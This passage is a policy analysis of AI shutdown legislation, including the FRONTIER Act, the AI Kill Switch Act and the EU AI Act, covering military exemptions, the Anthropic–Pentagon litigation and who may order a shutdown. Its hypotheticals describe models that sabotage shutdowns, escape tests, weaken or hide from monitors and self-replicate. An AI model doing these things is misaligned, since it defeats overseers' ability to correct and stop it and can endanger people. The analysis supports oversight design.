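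Laboratories can fairly object that detailed reports about unreleased models could reveal trade secrets or help attackers. The FRONTIER Act makes the reports confidential and limits which officials can read them, but this only partly answers the objection, because a government database of laboratories' worst security failures would attract thieves.

The table compares the three texts.

| Event | AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | FRONTIER Act (bill) | EU AI Act (law) |
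|---|---|---|---|
| A model sabotages a staged shutdown | Exempt | Unclear whether the company must report it | Probably exempt before release |
| Models escape a test and break into another company | Unclear | Report; order only if there is an imminent catastrophic risk | Probably covered for a released model, doubtful for a prototype |
| An unreleased model weakens a monitor during AI research | Covered, if the Act applies to internal models | Report if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Doubtful |

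### Exempting the test but not the escape

A better exemption would protect the behaviour a test is meant to provoke, but only while it stays within systems the developer has listed in advance. It would cover ExploitGym's simulated attacks but not the agents' unauthorised internet access, even before they reached Hugging Face.

The developer would need permission from the owner of any outside system on the list. Otherwise, a developer could list the whole internet. A bank that hired OpenAI to attack its network could still give that permission. Developers should also have to keep the list with the test records, so that nobody could expand it after an escape.

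The main risk is that companies would respond by running dangerous tests less often. A laboratory that expects an escape to shut down its business might prefer not to find out what its models can do. Legislators could reduce this risk by making the consequences depend on how far the model gets. If the model leaves the test environment but stays inside the company's systems, the company would have to report the escape. The government could issue an order only if the model reached someone else's systems, or if there was good evidence that it soon would.

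American rules on dangerous pathogens already work roughly this way. Approved laboratories can grow the pathogens, but they must tell the authorities promptly if one gets past the main containment barriers, even if nobody falls ill. AI laboratories would probably have to report more often, because they run huge numbers of software tests. Officials could let companies group minor escapes with the same cause into one report.

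An order after an escape should also apply to the setup that failed. The FRONTIER Act allows this because the Secretary can restrict particular uses of a model or make a restriction depend on whether safeguards are in place. An order could have stopped OpenAI from running the prototype, and from testing GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards until it had fixed the environment, while letting customers keep using the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol.

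## Exemptions for defence and national security

Armed forces use many of the same AI models as hospitals and banks, so a shutdown order meant to protect a company's civilian customers could also take a model away from soldiers. The European Union's AI Act deals with this by excluding military use. California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act exclude lawful federal activity from the definition of catastrophic risk, and the AI Kill Switch Act doesn't mention defence.

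### Excluding military use

Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems sold, deployed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies whether the user is an army or a private company working for one. According to one of the Act's explanatory recitals, a company that sells a system for both military and civilian purposes must comply with the Act, but the army's own use of that system is exempt. If the army lends the system to a relief agency, the Act applies to the agency's use of it for relief work.

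The EU had little choice about excluding national security from the AI Act, because its treaties make it the sole responsibility of each member state. But the exclusion mentions only AI "systems", whereas the Act's exclusion for scientific research covers both systems and models. A developer that sells a general-purpose model in Europe therefore probably has to assess the model's systemic risks even if armies are among its customers. The Act probably would not apply at all to a model built for one defence ministry and never sold to anyone else.

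The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened its own AI treaty for signature in September 2024. The treaty does not cover national defence. Countries also don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The treaty gives nobody the power to stop a dangerous model, though countries are to assess whether they need a moratorium or ban on certain uses.

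### Excluding government activity from the definition of risk

SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act exclude any risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk, without exempting the military by name. Whether deaths count under these definitions can therefore depend on who caused them and whether they acted lawfully.

Suppose someone writes malware with help from a frontier model, and that help isn't publicly available. The malware opens the gates of a dam, and the flood kills 60 people. The table applies the FRONTIER Act's definition to this case.

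| Who uses the malware | Does the risk count? |
|---|---|
| A criminal gang | Yes |
| A US military unit following a lawful order | No |
| The same unit following an unlawful order | Yes |
| A private contractor working for that unit | Unclear |
| The British armed forces | Yes |
| The police force of a US state | Yes |

The contractor's case is unclear because the bill doesn't define "activity of the Federal Government". The British case is odd because a developer would have to plan for misuse by an American ally but not for the same operation by American forces.

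It's also hard to know in advance what will be lawful. The laws of war allow an attack that kills civilians if the expected deaths aren't excessive compared with the military advantage, and people can argue about that for years afterwards. Before suspending a model over the military's use of it, the Secretary of Commerce would have to conclude that another government department was breaking the law, which seems unlikely to happen quickly, if at all.

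Honest mistakes are probably outside the definition too. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter jet and shot it down, killing 290 people. If a model made the same mistake with nobody supervising it, the government could argue that defending the ship was lawful. Even without the exclusion, the case might not fit any of the listed scenarios, which leave out most honest mistakes.

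California had a good reason for its exclusion. The US Constitution limits a state's power over federal operations. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920), the Supreme Court held that Maryland couldn't punish a Post Office driver for carrying the mail without a state driving licence. By the same reasoning, a state almost certainly can't tell the US military which software to use. SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract.

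Congress doesn't have this problem, because the Constitution gives it the power to make rules for the armed forces. The FRONTIER Act's drafters seem to have copied the exclusion along with the rest of California's definition. They may also have wanted to protect the military, but they could have done that with a clause that dealt directly with military use.

### Confidential deployments

The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act lets developers postpone publishing their report on a new model if the deployment is confidential "for reasons of security or national security". They must still send the report to the Under Secretary for AI Security by the time they deploy the model. They must publish it when they first deploy the model without those restrictions, so a model that only the Pentagon ever uses might never have a public report.

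This is a sensible compromise because at least one civilian official sees the risk assessment, but the wording is a bit loose. "Security" isn't limited to government customers, so a bank might qualify. Supplying a model mainly for the customer to evaluate doesn't count as deployment, and a military pilot project could easily fit that description.

Incident reporting is a bigger problem, because a developer may never learn that a military copy of its model has escaped. The developer would have to report the escape, since the exclusion for federal activity doesn't cover loss of control. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic can't view the prompts that the Defense Department gives its Claude models. The government version of Claude scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores.

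The military has no duty to report under this part of the bill. It would also have a reason not to tell the developer about an incident, because state attorneys general can ask to receive the incident reports and the reporting provisions don't mention classified information. If a cautious officer said nothing, the Under Secretary could remain unaware of escapes from weapons laboratories, even while hearing about every escape from a bank.

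### One model with three customers

Suppose a company sells the same model to a hospital chain, several banks and a military command. The hospitals and banks use it through the company's servers, but the command runs its own copy on a classified network. The hospitals' copy blocks an instruction to shut it down and starts spreading through the machines that control ventilators. Engineers expect it to kill more than 50 people within a week. The military copy has the same weights but hasn't misbehaved.

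| Text | Status | Can an order cover the hospitals and banks? | Can it cover the military copy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Law | No shutdown power | No shutdown power |
| EU AI Act | Law | Yes | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Yes | Possibly, but only through the developer |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Yes | Possibly, but only through the developer |

In the EU, the European Commission could require the developer to withdraw the model from the market. If the command belonged to a European army, it could keep using its copy, because the recital says the Act shouldn't affect a military's ability to use a system also on sale to civilians.

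The case meets the FRONTIER Act's trigger because the danger at the hospitals has nothing to do with federal activity. The exclusion limits which risks count, not which copies an order can cover, so the Secretary of Commerce could restrict the model's deployment for everyone, or for everyone except the command. As with open-weight models, the order would mainly bind the developer. The developer could stop sending the command new versions, but the command could keep using the copy it had.

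If the military's copy of the model were misbehaving, the developer could argue that the risk came from lawful federal activity. The Secretary could reply that the government's activity was running the model, and that the model's escape from control was not part of that activity. The Secretary's argument is better, but it would be awkward to make against the Pentagon.

The Kill Switch Act has no defence clause, but that doesn't exempt defence work, since national security work is one of the factors officials must consider when they update the bill's coverage. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, a company that supplies the military can be a "covered entity", but the military command itself can't, because it doesn't earn $500 million a year from the model.

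The bill also requires covered companies to maintain the technical ability to shut their technology down. Most developers would have to build that ability from scratch for copies on classified networks. The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic can't "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the Defense Department has deployed it. If the requirement applied to military copies, Anthropic would have to add a remote off switch to them.

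The Pentagon would strongly object to a shutdown switch outside the military command's control. When it blacklisted Anthropic in March 2026, one of its stated fears was that the company might disable Claude during a military operation. An enemy could also try to find the switch and use it. It would be safer to give the switch to the command and have the Defense Secretary relay the shutdown order, but the bill doesn't provide for that.

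Before issuing an order, the Secretary of Homeland Security must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but not the Secretary of Defense. The omission looks like an oversight, because the order has to be proportionate and only the military knows what its copy of the AI system is doing. The Director oversees the intelligence agencies, some of which are part of the Defense Department, but doesn't command troops. In practice, someone would probably consult the Defense Department anyway, and the President could settle a disagreement.

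Suppose the command uses the model to help track incoming missiles. Homeland Security estimates a 1-in-1,000 chance that the military copy will fail this week in a way that kills 200 people. The command estimates that losing the model would add a 1-in-1,000 chance of missing an attack that kills 500. The expected deaths are:

Leaving the copy on: 1/1,000 × 200 = 0.2

Switching it off: 1/1,000 × 500 = 0.5

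On these numbers the copy should stay on, but an official who knew only the first estimate would probably switch it off. That would be the right decision if the command used the model to write meeting summaries. The bill lets an order suspend a single account or user, so Homeland Security could stop the hospitals' access without affecting the command's.

Some government bodies don't have a separate copy of the AI model they use. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. A general shutdown of the commercial service would have cut off the agency too, perhaps during an epidemic.

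### The case for an exemption

The main argument for an exemption is that commanders planning an operation need to know that a civilian agency won't remove a tool halfway through it. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI) similarly argues that a company can refuse the military's business, but can't become part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". The argument is weaker against a government agency than against a company, because the agency and the military both answer to the President.

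Secrecy is another problem, because the Kill Switch Act requires a company that receives an order to notify each user as far as practicable, preserve records of how the model was running, and accept checks that may include on-site inspection. Each of these could reveal where the military uses a model and for what. A law could solve this by using inspectors with security clearances, so secrecy is more a reason to adapt the procedures for military use than to drop them.

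The military also has its own rules. The 2023 version of the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09 requires weapons designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials have to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. A 2024 White House framework also prohibits agencies from using AI to remove a human from the decisions that lead to a president's use of nuclear weapons.

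These rules impose constraints, but they weren't designed for this purpose. The directive covers weapons and expressly excludes cyber capabilities, so it wouldn't apply to the dam malware. It also doesn't cover a model that helps analysts choose targets but controls no weapon. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes a regulatory gap in target selection and finds that the department applies a standard of meaningful human control only "in a disjointed form". DiNapoli, an Army lawyer, wants the department to apply such a standard consistently when choosing and attacking targets.

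Promising to keep a "human in the loop" doesn't fill the gap either because, as DiNapoli points out, whether a human is in the loop depends on which decision you look at. A driver using cruise control is in charge of the car but only monitors its speed. A pilot who sends out a group of armed drones might control the mission but have no part in choosing what each drone hits. SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act could have the same problem with "meaningful human oversight".

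### The case against an exemption

A model can do more damage in a military command than almost anywhere else. Governments also get some of the most capable models early. The district court cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Defense Department, started using Anthropic's new Mythos model around April 2026. This was weeks after the department had declared the company a national security risk.

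Shared weights make a full exemption especially hard to defend. If the hospitals' copy has learned to block shutdown commands, the military copy probably has too. The military copy could also keep the fault for longer. According to the court's order, deployed Claude models don't change. To fix one, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which cloud companies and the department then test before anyone can use it in operations. That testing is valuable, but until it is finished, the command must either keep running the faulty model or go without one.

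The military version may also have fewer safeguards. Anthropic's commercial models have a system that can sometimes intervene when it detects harmful activity, while the government version only records risk scores. There are good reasons for this, since intelligence analysts have to ask about bombs, but it makes the model's own alignment more important.

Outside review is weak because few people can see how these systems are used. DiNapoli cites the law professor Ashley Deeks, who calls the combination of secret government and opaque AI a "double black box". Even the official who signs off on a system may not understand why it chose a target, and the public can't find out that the system chose it. The Defense Department can also rewrite Directive 3000.09 without congressional approval.

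A full exemption would probably also attract work that doesn't need it, because some companies would try to avoid a suspension by moving dangerous projects under defence contracts. The word "exclusively" in the EU's exemption guards against this fairly well. The phrase "lawful activity of the Federal Government" is less reliable, because a court might decide that a contractor's research was part of the government's activity.

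### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

AI law has few rules on military use, so the limits on the Defense Department's use of Claude came from a contract. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either restriction.

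In autumn 2025 the department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Like the FRONTIER Act's exclusion, that phrase makes legality the only limit. Anthropic accepted most of the changes but kept the two restrictions. It thought that Claude wasn't reliable enough to make lethal decisions by itself, and that AI enabled forms of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address".

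On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

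The district court in California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism of the government. The government admitted that no statute allowed Hegseth to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. The law behind the formal designation defines a supply chain risk as a risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. The court held that openly insisting on contract terms isn't sabotage.

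The government's explanation also changed during the case. In mid-March an official said Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later he no longer made that claim. By the summer, the government's main argument was that the company might poison a future version of the model.

But the department had also acted under another law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and Anthropic had to challenge that action in the federal appeals court in Washington. It lost two to one on 25 September. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that Claude was a national security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The court held that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under the Act or the Constitution, according to Clearinghouse's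 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Two courts considered mostly the same events and reached nearly opposite conclusions within a month. This was partly because they applied different statutes, but they also disagreed about the Constitution. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which Clearinghouse still listed as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

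AFPI has a point that a software company shouldn't decide how the country fights. Contract terms are also a poor safety rule, because the supplier can't see whether the customer is following them. And if one company insists on a limit, the department can buy from another that doesn't. Hegseth told Anthropic that many other suppliers had never raised the concerns Anthropic had.

Procurement powers are no better as a test of catastrophic risk, because they were designed for suppliers that might compromise the military's systems. Neither statute addresses whether Claude might kill more than 50 people if the military used it exactly as intended, which was much closer to what Anthropic was worried about. If Congress wants that risk assessed, it will have to require the assessment in an AI law.

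### Secret reviews, waivers and notice to Congress

A law could apply the same trigger to military models as to civilian ones but have people with security clearances decide whether a case meets it. American nuclear weapons plants have an arrangement like this. In 1988 Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose experts can inspect the plants and recommend that the Energy Secretary make changes. If the board finds an imminent or severe threat to public health, it also sends its recommendation to the President, who decides whether to accept it.

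An AI version could send the hospital case to a panel with security clearance on the day of the civilian order. The panel would check whether the military copy had the same fault and what the command was using it for. It would need a legal right to see the model's records, because otherwise the department would decide what it saw. The Energy Department tried to narrow the nuclear board's access in 2018, and Congress had to strengthen that access by statute.

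A waiver would be quicker. The civilian shutdown order would cover every copy of the model by default, but the Defense Secretary could keep the military copy running by signing a written statement of why the command needed it and what would happen if it misbehaved. This would require the person with the best information to justify the exemption, and it would record who made the decision in case the model later killed people.

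The waiver should expire after a couple of weeks, although an expiry date may not achieve much by itself. Federal waste law lets the President exempt a government site for a year at a time when that is in the "paramount interest" of the country. President Clinton used that power in 1995 for a secret air base in Nevada, after former workers sued over the burning of toxic waste, and later presidents kept renewing the exemption. However, the exemption only protected classified information about the base from disclosure, and the base still had to handle its waste safely. An AI waiver could likewise keep the details secret while still requiring the command to test its copy for the fault.

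A waiver law should also name an adviser who isn't responsible for buying the model or running the operation. The Pentagon's own regulations required a risk assessment from the Under Secretary for Intelligence before it could designate Anthropic. The assessment came instead from Emil Michael, another under secretary, who was then negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The district court held that this broke the department's rules.

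Relying on reports to Congress is the weakest option. The Kill Switch Act requires one after every order, but sets no deadline and doesn't provide for a classified version. The supply chain law that the district court considered is stricter, requiring the Defense Secretary to explain to congressional committees which milder measures he considered and why they wouldn't work. Hegseth sent six identical notices that didn't discuss any milder measures.

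The court treated that omission as a violation, but its ruling came six months after Hegseth's announcement, which is far too slow for a faulty model in a missile-tracking system. A waiver law could instead let a waiver take effect only once the committees have a notice with the required facts, such as what the fault is, which command has the model and who is monitoring it. Members of Congress might still ignore the notice, but the Defense Secretary would at least have to learn these facts before signing.

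## Who decides that the shutdown trigger has been met

Even a carefully written trigger requires someone to look at the evidence and decide whether a model meets it. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) call it "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act are fairly clear about who decides, but much less clear about who checks the decision and what happens if the official gets a warning and does nothing.

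| Text | Status | Who decides | Who can overrule the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed | The developer, under conditions it wrote itself | A court, if the attorney general sued |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill | Secretary of Homeland Security | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill | Secretary of Commerce | Federal district court in Washington, after a final order |
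| Anthropic's draft | Leaked draft | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Presumably a higher court |
| Sobel's amendment (UK) | Proposed amendment | Secretary of State | The courts, by judicial review |
| EU AI Act | Law | European Commission | EU courts |

### Letting the developer decide

SB 1047 would have required developers, before they started training a model, to have a way to shut it down promptly. They would also have had to write down the conditions in which they would do so. The final version would have required them to consider the harm a shutdown could do to critical infrastructure, and it limited the shutdown requirement to copies under the developer's control.

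Of the possible decision-makers, the developer can act fastest and usually knows the model best. An engineer with the right access can stop a model in minutes. But the developer loses revenue in a shutdown, and a company that writes its own shutdown conditions can choose ones it never expects to meet.

Companies can take some shutdown decisions away from whoever is on duty by automating them. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points to the safety systems at refineries and chemical plants, which halt a process in hazardous conditions. Engineers choose the pressure at which the plant stops in advance, so the decision doesn't depend on a shift manager who is worried about lost output. An AI company could similarly run a program that cuts off any agent that tries to copy the model's weights. The program would sometimes cut off an agent by mistake, but restarting one agent is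 much less disruptive than suspending a model for everyone.

This only works while the company controls its own servers. In the Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), Bambauer and Nguyen imagine a rogue model that has changed the passwords and locked its controllers out, but they consider such scenarios good science fiction and a bad basis for policy. They dismiss the risk too easily, given that models did get out of OpenAI's test environment in July, and the risk is a good reason to test the switch regularly. Their title makes the bolder claim that the switch itself would cause the disaster. That could happen if hospitals depended on the model or if an enemy forged an order. The Kill Switch Act doesn't specify how a company would check that an order is genuine.

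### Homeland Security under the Kill Switch Act

Under the U.S. House text of the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary decides whether a covered incident has occurred, acting through the director of the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA. If one has, an order can go out the same day. The bill doesn't require a hearing, written reasons for the company or any particular strength of evidence, but the Secretary has to report the determination to Congress.

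The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request counts as denied. The company can also ask the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review the order, but must file within 60 days.

American courts often refuse to hear a company that is still asking an agency to reconsider, so the five-day limit at least stops an official from delaying court review by leaving the petition unanswered. But it also lets the Secretary refuse the petition without giving a reason. An appeals court normally hears no witnesses and works from the agency's record, which here might be a one-page order and some log files. The bill doesn't stop the court from suspending an order while it considers the case, but the judges would have little evidence on which to base that decision.

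The order also has no end date, and the bill does not require the Secretary to lift it. A company that fixed the fault in the tenth week would already have missed the deadline for going to court. It would have to ask the Secretary to end the order and then try to sue over the answer.

A company that disobeys could pay up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. But the bill excuses a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. Read literally, this exception covers a shutdown switch that doesn't work, although the drafters probably had faulty paperwork in mind. The company would then have a month to repair the switch while the model kept running.

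### Commerce under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act has much more procedure. Under the July text by the U.S. House of Representatives, which Representative Trahan has since revised, an evaluator's 72-hour referral can start the process, but the Secretary of Commerce can also act without one.

The Secretary needs only a "preliminary determination" to issue a provisional order. To skip the usual notice and chance to fix the problem, the Secretary must explain in writing why the risk is too imminent to allow them. The order takes effect when the company receives it, and congressional committees get a copy within three days.

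The company then has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The company can see everything the Secretary relied on, and the Secretary has to show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The Secretary can pick the hearing officer. A company that thinks it has fixed the problem can apply to have the order lifted and must get an answer within 14 days.

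If the Secretary has published methods for assessing such risks, the department must apply them to the model before issuing a final order and include the results with the written finding. The Secretary can avoid this duty by never publishing any methods.

Only the federal district court in Washington can hear a challenge, and only after the Secretary issues a final order. Using a single court avoids conflicts like the one this year, when two courts reached nearly opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. But the Secretary can let a provisional order lapse after its 45 days without issuing a final one, and then no court can review it in the ordinary way. If the model's use is worth $20 million a day, one official's decision would cause $900 million of lost use. The Secretary can't issue another provisional order on the same facts, which at least limits the damage.

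The bill makes an exception for claims that the emergency section, or the Secretary's authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. This may not cover a company that accepts the law as valid but argues that the Secretary used it as a punishment. Anthropic made that sort of argument about the Pentagon, and the district court in California agreed. A court might still hear the company's claim, because judges are reluctant to read a statute as barring constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the Supreme Court let a dismissed CIA employee bring such claims even though the agency's director had very wide discretion to fire people. Congress could easily write a clearer exception.

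The company could get to court faster over an order from the wrong agency. If another department restricts a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, the restriction is unenforceable and the company can sue at once. Officials could try to avoid this by giving a different reason, such as the risk of foreign espionage.

A company earning $20 million a day might disobey an order and pay the $10 million daily fine. The criminal penalty probably matters more, since anyone who wilfully breaks an order could spend up to 10 years in prison. The Kill Switch Act has no criminal penalty.

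### A judge under Anthropic's draft

According to Tech Times UK, Anthropic's draft requires the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge before it can stop a model, rather than having a judge review the order afterwards.

Suppose two competent experts disagree about whether a model has copied itself onto outside servers. The Secretary of Commerce could reasonably believe either of them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a court can overturn a final order only if the order is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, so the court would probably uphold it. If the government instead had to get a shutdown order from a judge first, the judge might find the evidence evenly balanced. The government would then lose, because the party asking for a court order normally has to prove its case.

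Going to a judge can be quick, since federal judges can grant a temporary restraining order within hours, without hearing the other side if necessary. Such an order lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it. Assessing the evidence is harder, because the judge might have only hours to weigh conflicting statements about a model's logs. Judges do decide technical cases about patents and toxic chemicals, but they usually have months to do so.

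### The same incident under three texts

Suppose a very large developer's model runs warehouses for a shipping company. On a Monday it hides its activity from a monitor and breaks into a chemical plant's control system, which lets it open valves. The developer's evaluator confirms this the same day and thinks a leak could kill more than 50 people. The developer disagrees and leaves the model running.

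The table assumes that the company and the evaluator take all the time the law allows, and that officials act on the day they receive a report. For Anthropic's draft, it also assumes that ordinary court rules apply.

| Day | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Company learns of the incident | Evaluator finds an imminent risk | Evaluator completes its assessment |
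| 3 | | Evaluator refers the model; provisional order | Evaluator reports; Commerce asks a judge |
| 4 | | | Judge could grant a temporary order |
| 13 | | Last day to ask for a hearing | |
| 15 | Company reports; Homeland Security issues an order | | |
| 17 | Last day to petition the Secretary | | |
| 18 | | | Temporary order ends unless the judge extends or replaces it |
| 22 | Silence counts as a refusal | | |
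| 43 | | Last day for the hearing decision | |
| 48 | | Provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it | |
| 75 | Last day to go to court | | |
| 138 | | Final order lapses unless the Secretary renews it | |

The Kill Switch Act has the simplest shutdown order but could easily be the slowest, because the company has 15 days to report an incident. By then it would be too late to prevent, for example, a leak at a chemical plant. Homeland Security could act sooner if the plant called, but a law shouldn't depend on that. A 24-hour deadline for incidents that put lives at risk, like California's, would fix most of the problem.

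All three texts assume that somebody can stop the model. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity instead, and that if companies won't act voluntarily, the realistic option is to go to court. Even a lawful power cut might not work, since on-site backup power kept data centres running in two recent events when they lost their grid connection. The paper also criticises current proposals for focusing on who decides and neglecting implementation. That is less true of the Kill Switch Act, which would make companies maintain the ability to shut a model down.

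### The European Commission's powers

Under the AI Act, the European Commission can already demand documents from a developer and evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to a danger. The Commission can start with a "structured dialogue", in which the developer offers commitments.

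The company normally gets at least 10 working days to respond before the Commission acts, unless the matter is too urgent. It can then challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but the decision stays in force unless the judges suspend it. The fine for ignoring the Commission can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater. For a company with total revenue of $20 million a day, 3% is $219 million, or about 11 days' revenue.

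The Commission has strong powers, but in the chemical plant case it would probably depend on the developer's own report to know there was anything to investigate. The Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but the Institute for Law & AI notes that OpenAI did not report an incident involving RubyGems, a library of software packages, and hasn't said whether it reported a breach in Australia. This may be partly because it is unclear what the duty covers.

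### Proposals without a settled decision-maker

Under the Senate negotiators' draft, a company could challenge a blocked release in federal court. According to Stan, the negotiators hadn't agreed in September how much power the government should have, and they disagreed mainly over who should run the safety tests. Senator Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts. Who runs the tests may matter more than which official signs the order, because a Secretary with no technical background will rarely overrule the people who ran them.

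Rep. Sara Jacobs's office promised that the SAFE AI Act would combine "targeted emergency authority" with due process, but its announcement didn't name the official who would use that authority.

*Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reports that Newsom's September order in California revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, including the kill switch. A panel of experts made the November recommendations, according to *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026). *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the recommendations would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its own successors without human input.

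A state shutdown power might survive the July version of the FRONTIER Act. The bill stops states from adding their own rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, which would probably rule out California's plan for mandatory testing. It doesn't list emergency shutdowns among those subjects, and its ban on other routes to a shutdown applies only to federal officials. If the state power survives, California could stop a model that the Secretary of Commerce had decided not to shut down. The company would argue that the Constitution doesn't let one state switch off a product for the whole country. An order limited to users in California would be easier to defend, but it wouldn't stop a model in Texas from attacking a plant in Los Angeles.

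### Nuclear accidents and terrorist attacks

Two older American laws also depend on an official declaration that a disaster has happened. The Price-Anderson Act, which covers compensation for nuclear accidents, has a trigger called an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". To declare one, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must find that a substantial amount of radiation left the site and that people or property outside it have suffered, or probably will suffer, substantial damage. The NRC's rules set thresholds for that damage, such as five people dead or in hospital within 30 days, or $5 million in losses. The statute makes the NRC's decision final and bars every court from reviewing it.

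The Treasury Secretary has a similar power under a 2002 law that makes the government share insurers' losses from terrorism. After consulting the Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security, the Treasury Secretary can certify an attack as an "act of terrorism" if the losses exceed $5 million. No court can review that decision either.

Neither law is a good model for a shutdown. Both laws govern who pays after the harm is done, so delay is tolerable. The NRC took more than a year to decide that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island didn't qualify. A final decision also helps people settle their claims, but barring the courts from reviewing it is much harder to justify when an official is closing part of a business.

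The NRC has never declared an extraordinary nuclear occurrence, and the Treasury has never certified an act of terrorism, even after the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013. This doesn't prove much, because there have been few candidates and the insured losses in Boston may have been too small to qualify. But senior officials may well hesitate to give an event a label as dramatic as "imminent catastrophic risk".

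The NRC's ordinary power to shut a reactor is more relevant. The NRC can make an order effective immediately if public safety requires this. The operator can ask for a hearing and argue that the order should not take effect in the meantime because it rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error" instead of adequate evidence. In 1987 the NRC used such an order to shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room staff had been sleeping on duty, and it did not have to predict how many people a meltdown might kill.

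The FRONTIER Act's "adequate evidence" test may come from this rule. If courts read the test the same way, the Secretary would need trustworthy facts but wouldn't have to prove that the risk was more likely than not real.

### Who knows enough, and who pays them

CISA knows a lot about cyberattacks, but it lost about a third of its staff in 2025 and has no special knowledge of pathogens. The Commerce Department has its own AI safety researchers. Under the FRONTIER Act, it would also get a new Under Secretary for AI Security, but *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July text creates the post in a single line of the definitions. This official would bring expertise but not much independence, because the Secretary would choose who fills the post.

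Evaluators should know the models well, but in both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft the developer hires or can pay them. Anthropic's draft bars payment that depends on the result, but an evaluator who wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the developer. Credit rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that sold risky mortgage securities paid for the ratings.

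The FRONTIER Act gives licensed evaluators another reason not to make a referral. It protects them from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe that happens, unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct. It doesn't clearly protect them from a developer's lawsuit over a false alarm, because no catastrophe occurred. The developer might lose, since the law requires referrals, but evaluators would still worry about being sued. Extending the protection to honest referrals would be an easy fix. An evaluator that missed an obvious danger could still lose its licence.

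*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* proposes placing independent examiners inside AI companies, modelled on the oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at every American nuclear power station, and the operator can't choose or dismiss them. This would be better than either bill's arrangement because the examiners' next contract wouldn't depend on the company they examine, although they could still grow too friendly with the people they see there every day.

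Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports and 18 other organisations argued in a 16 September letter to Senate leaders that safety should not be left to companies. They want the government to set binding standards and require independent audits, including for models that companies use only internally. They don't ask for a shutdown power or say who should hold one, but their principle rules out SB 1047's approach of letting developers write their own conditions for a shutdown. A fair reply is that officials would still need the companies' engineers to explain what a model had done, whoever set the standard.

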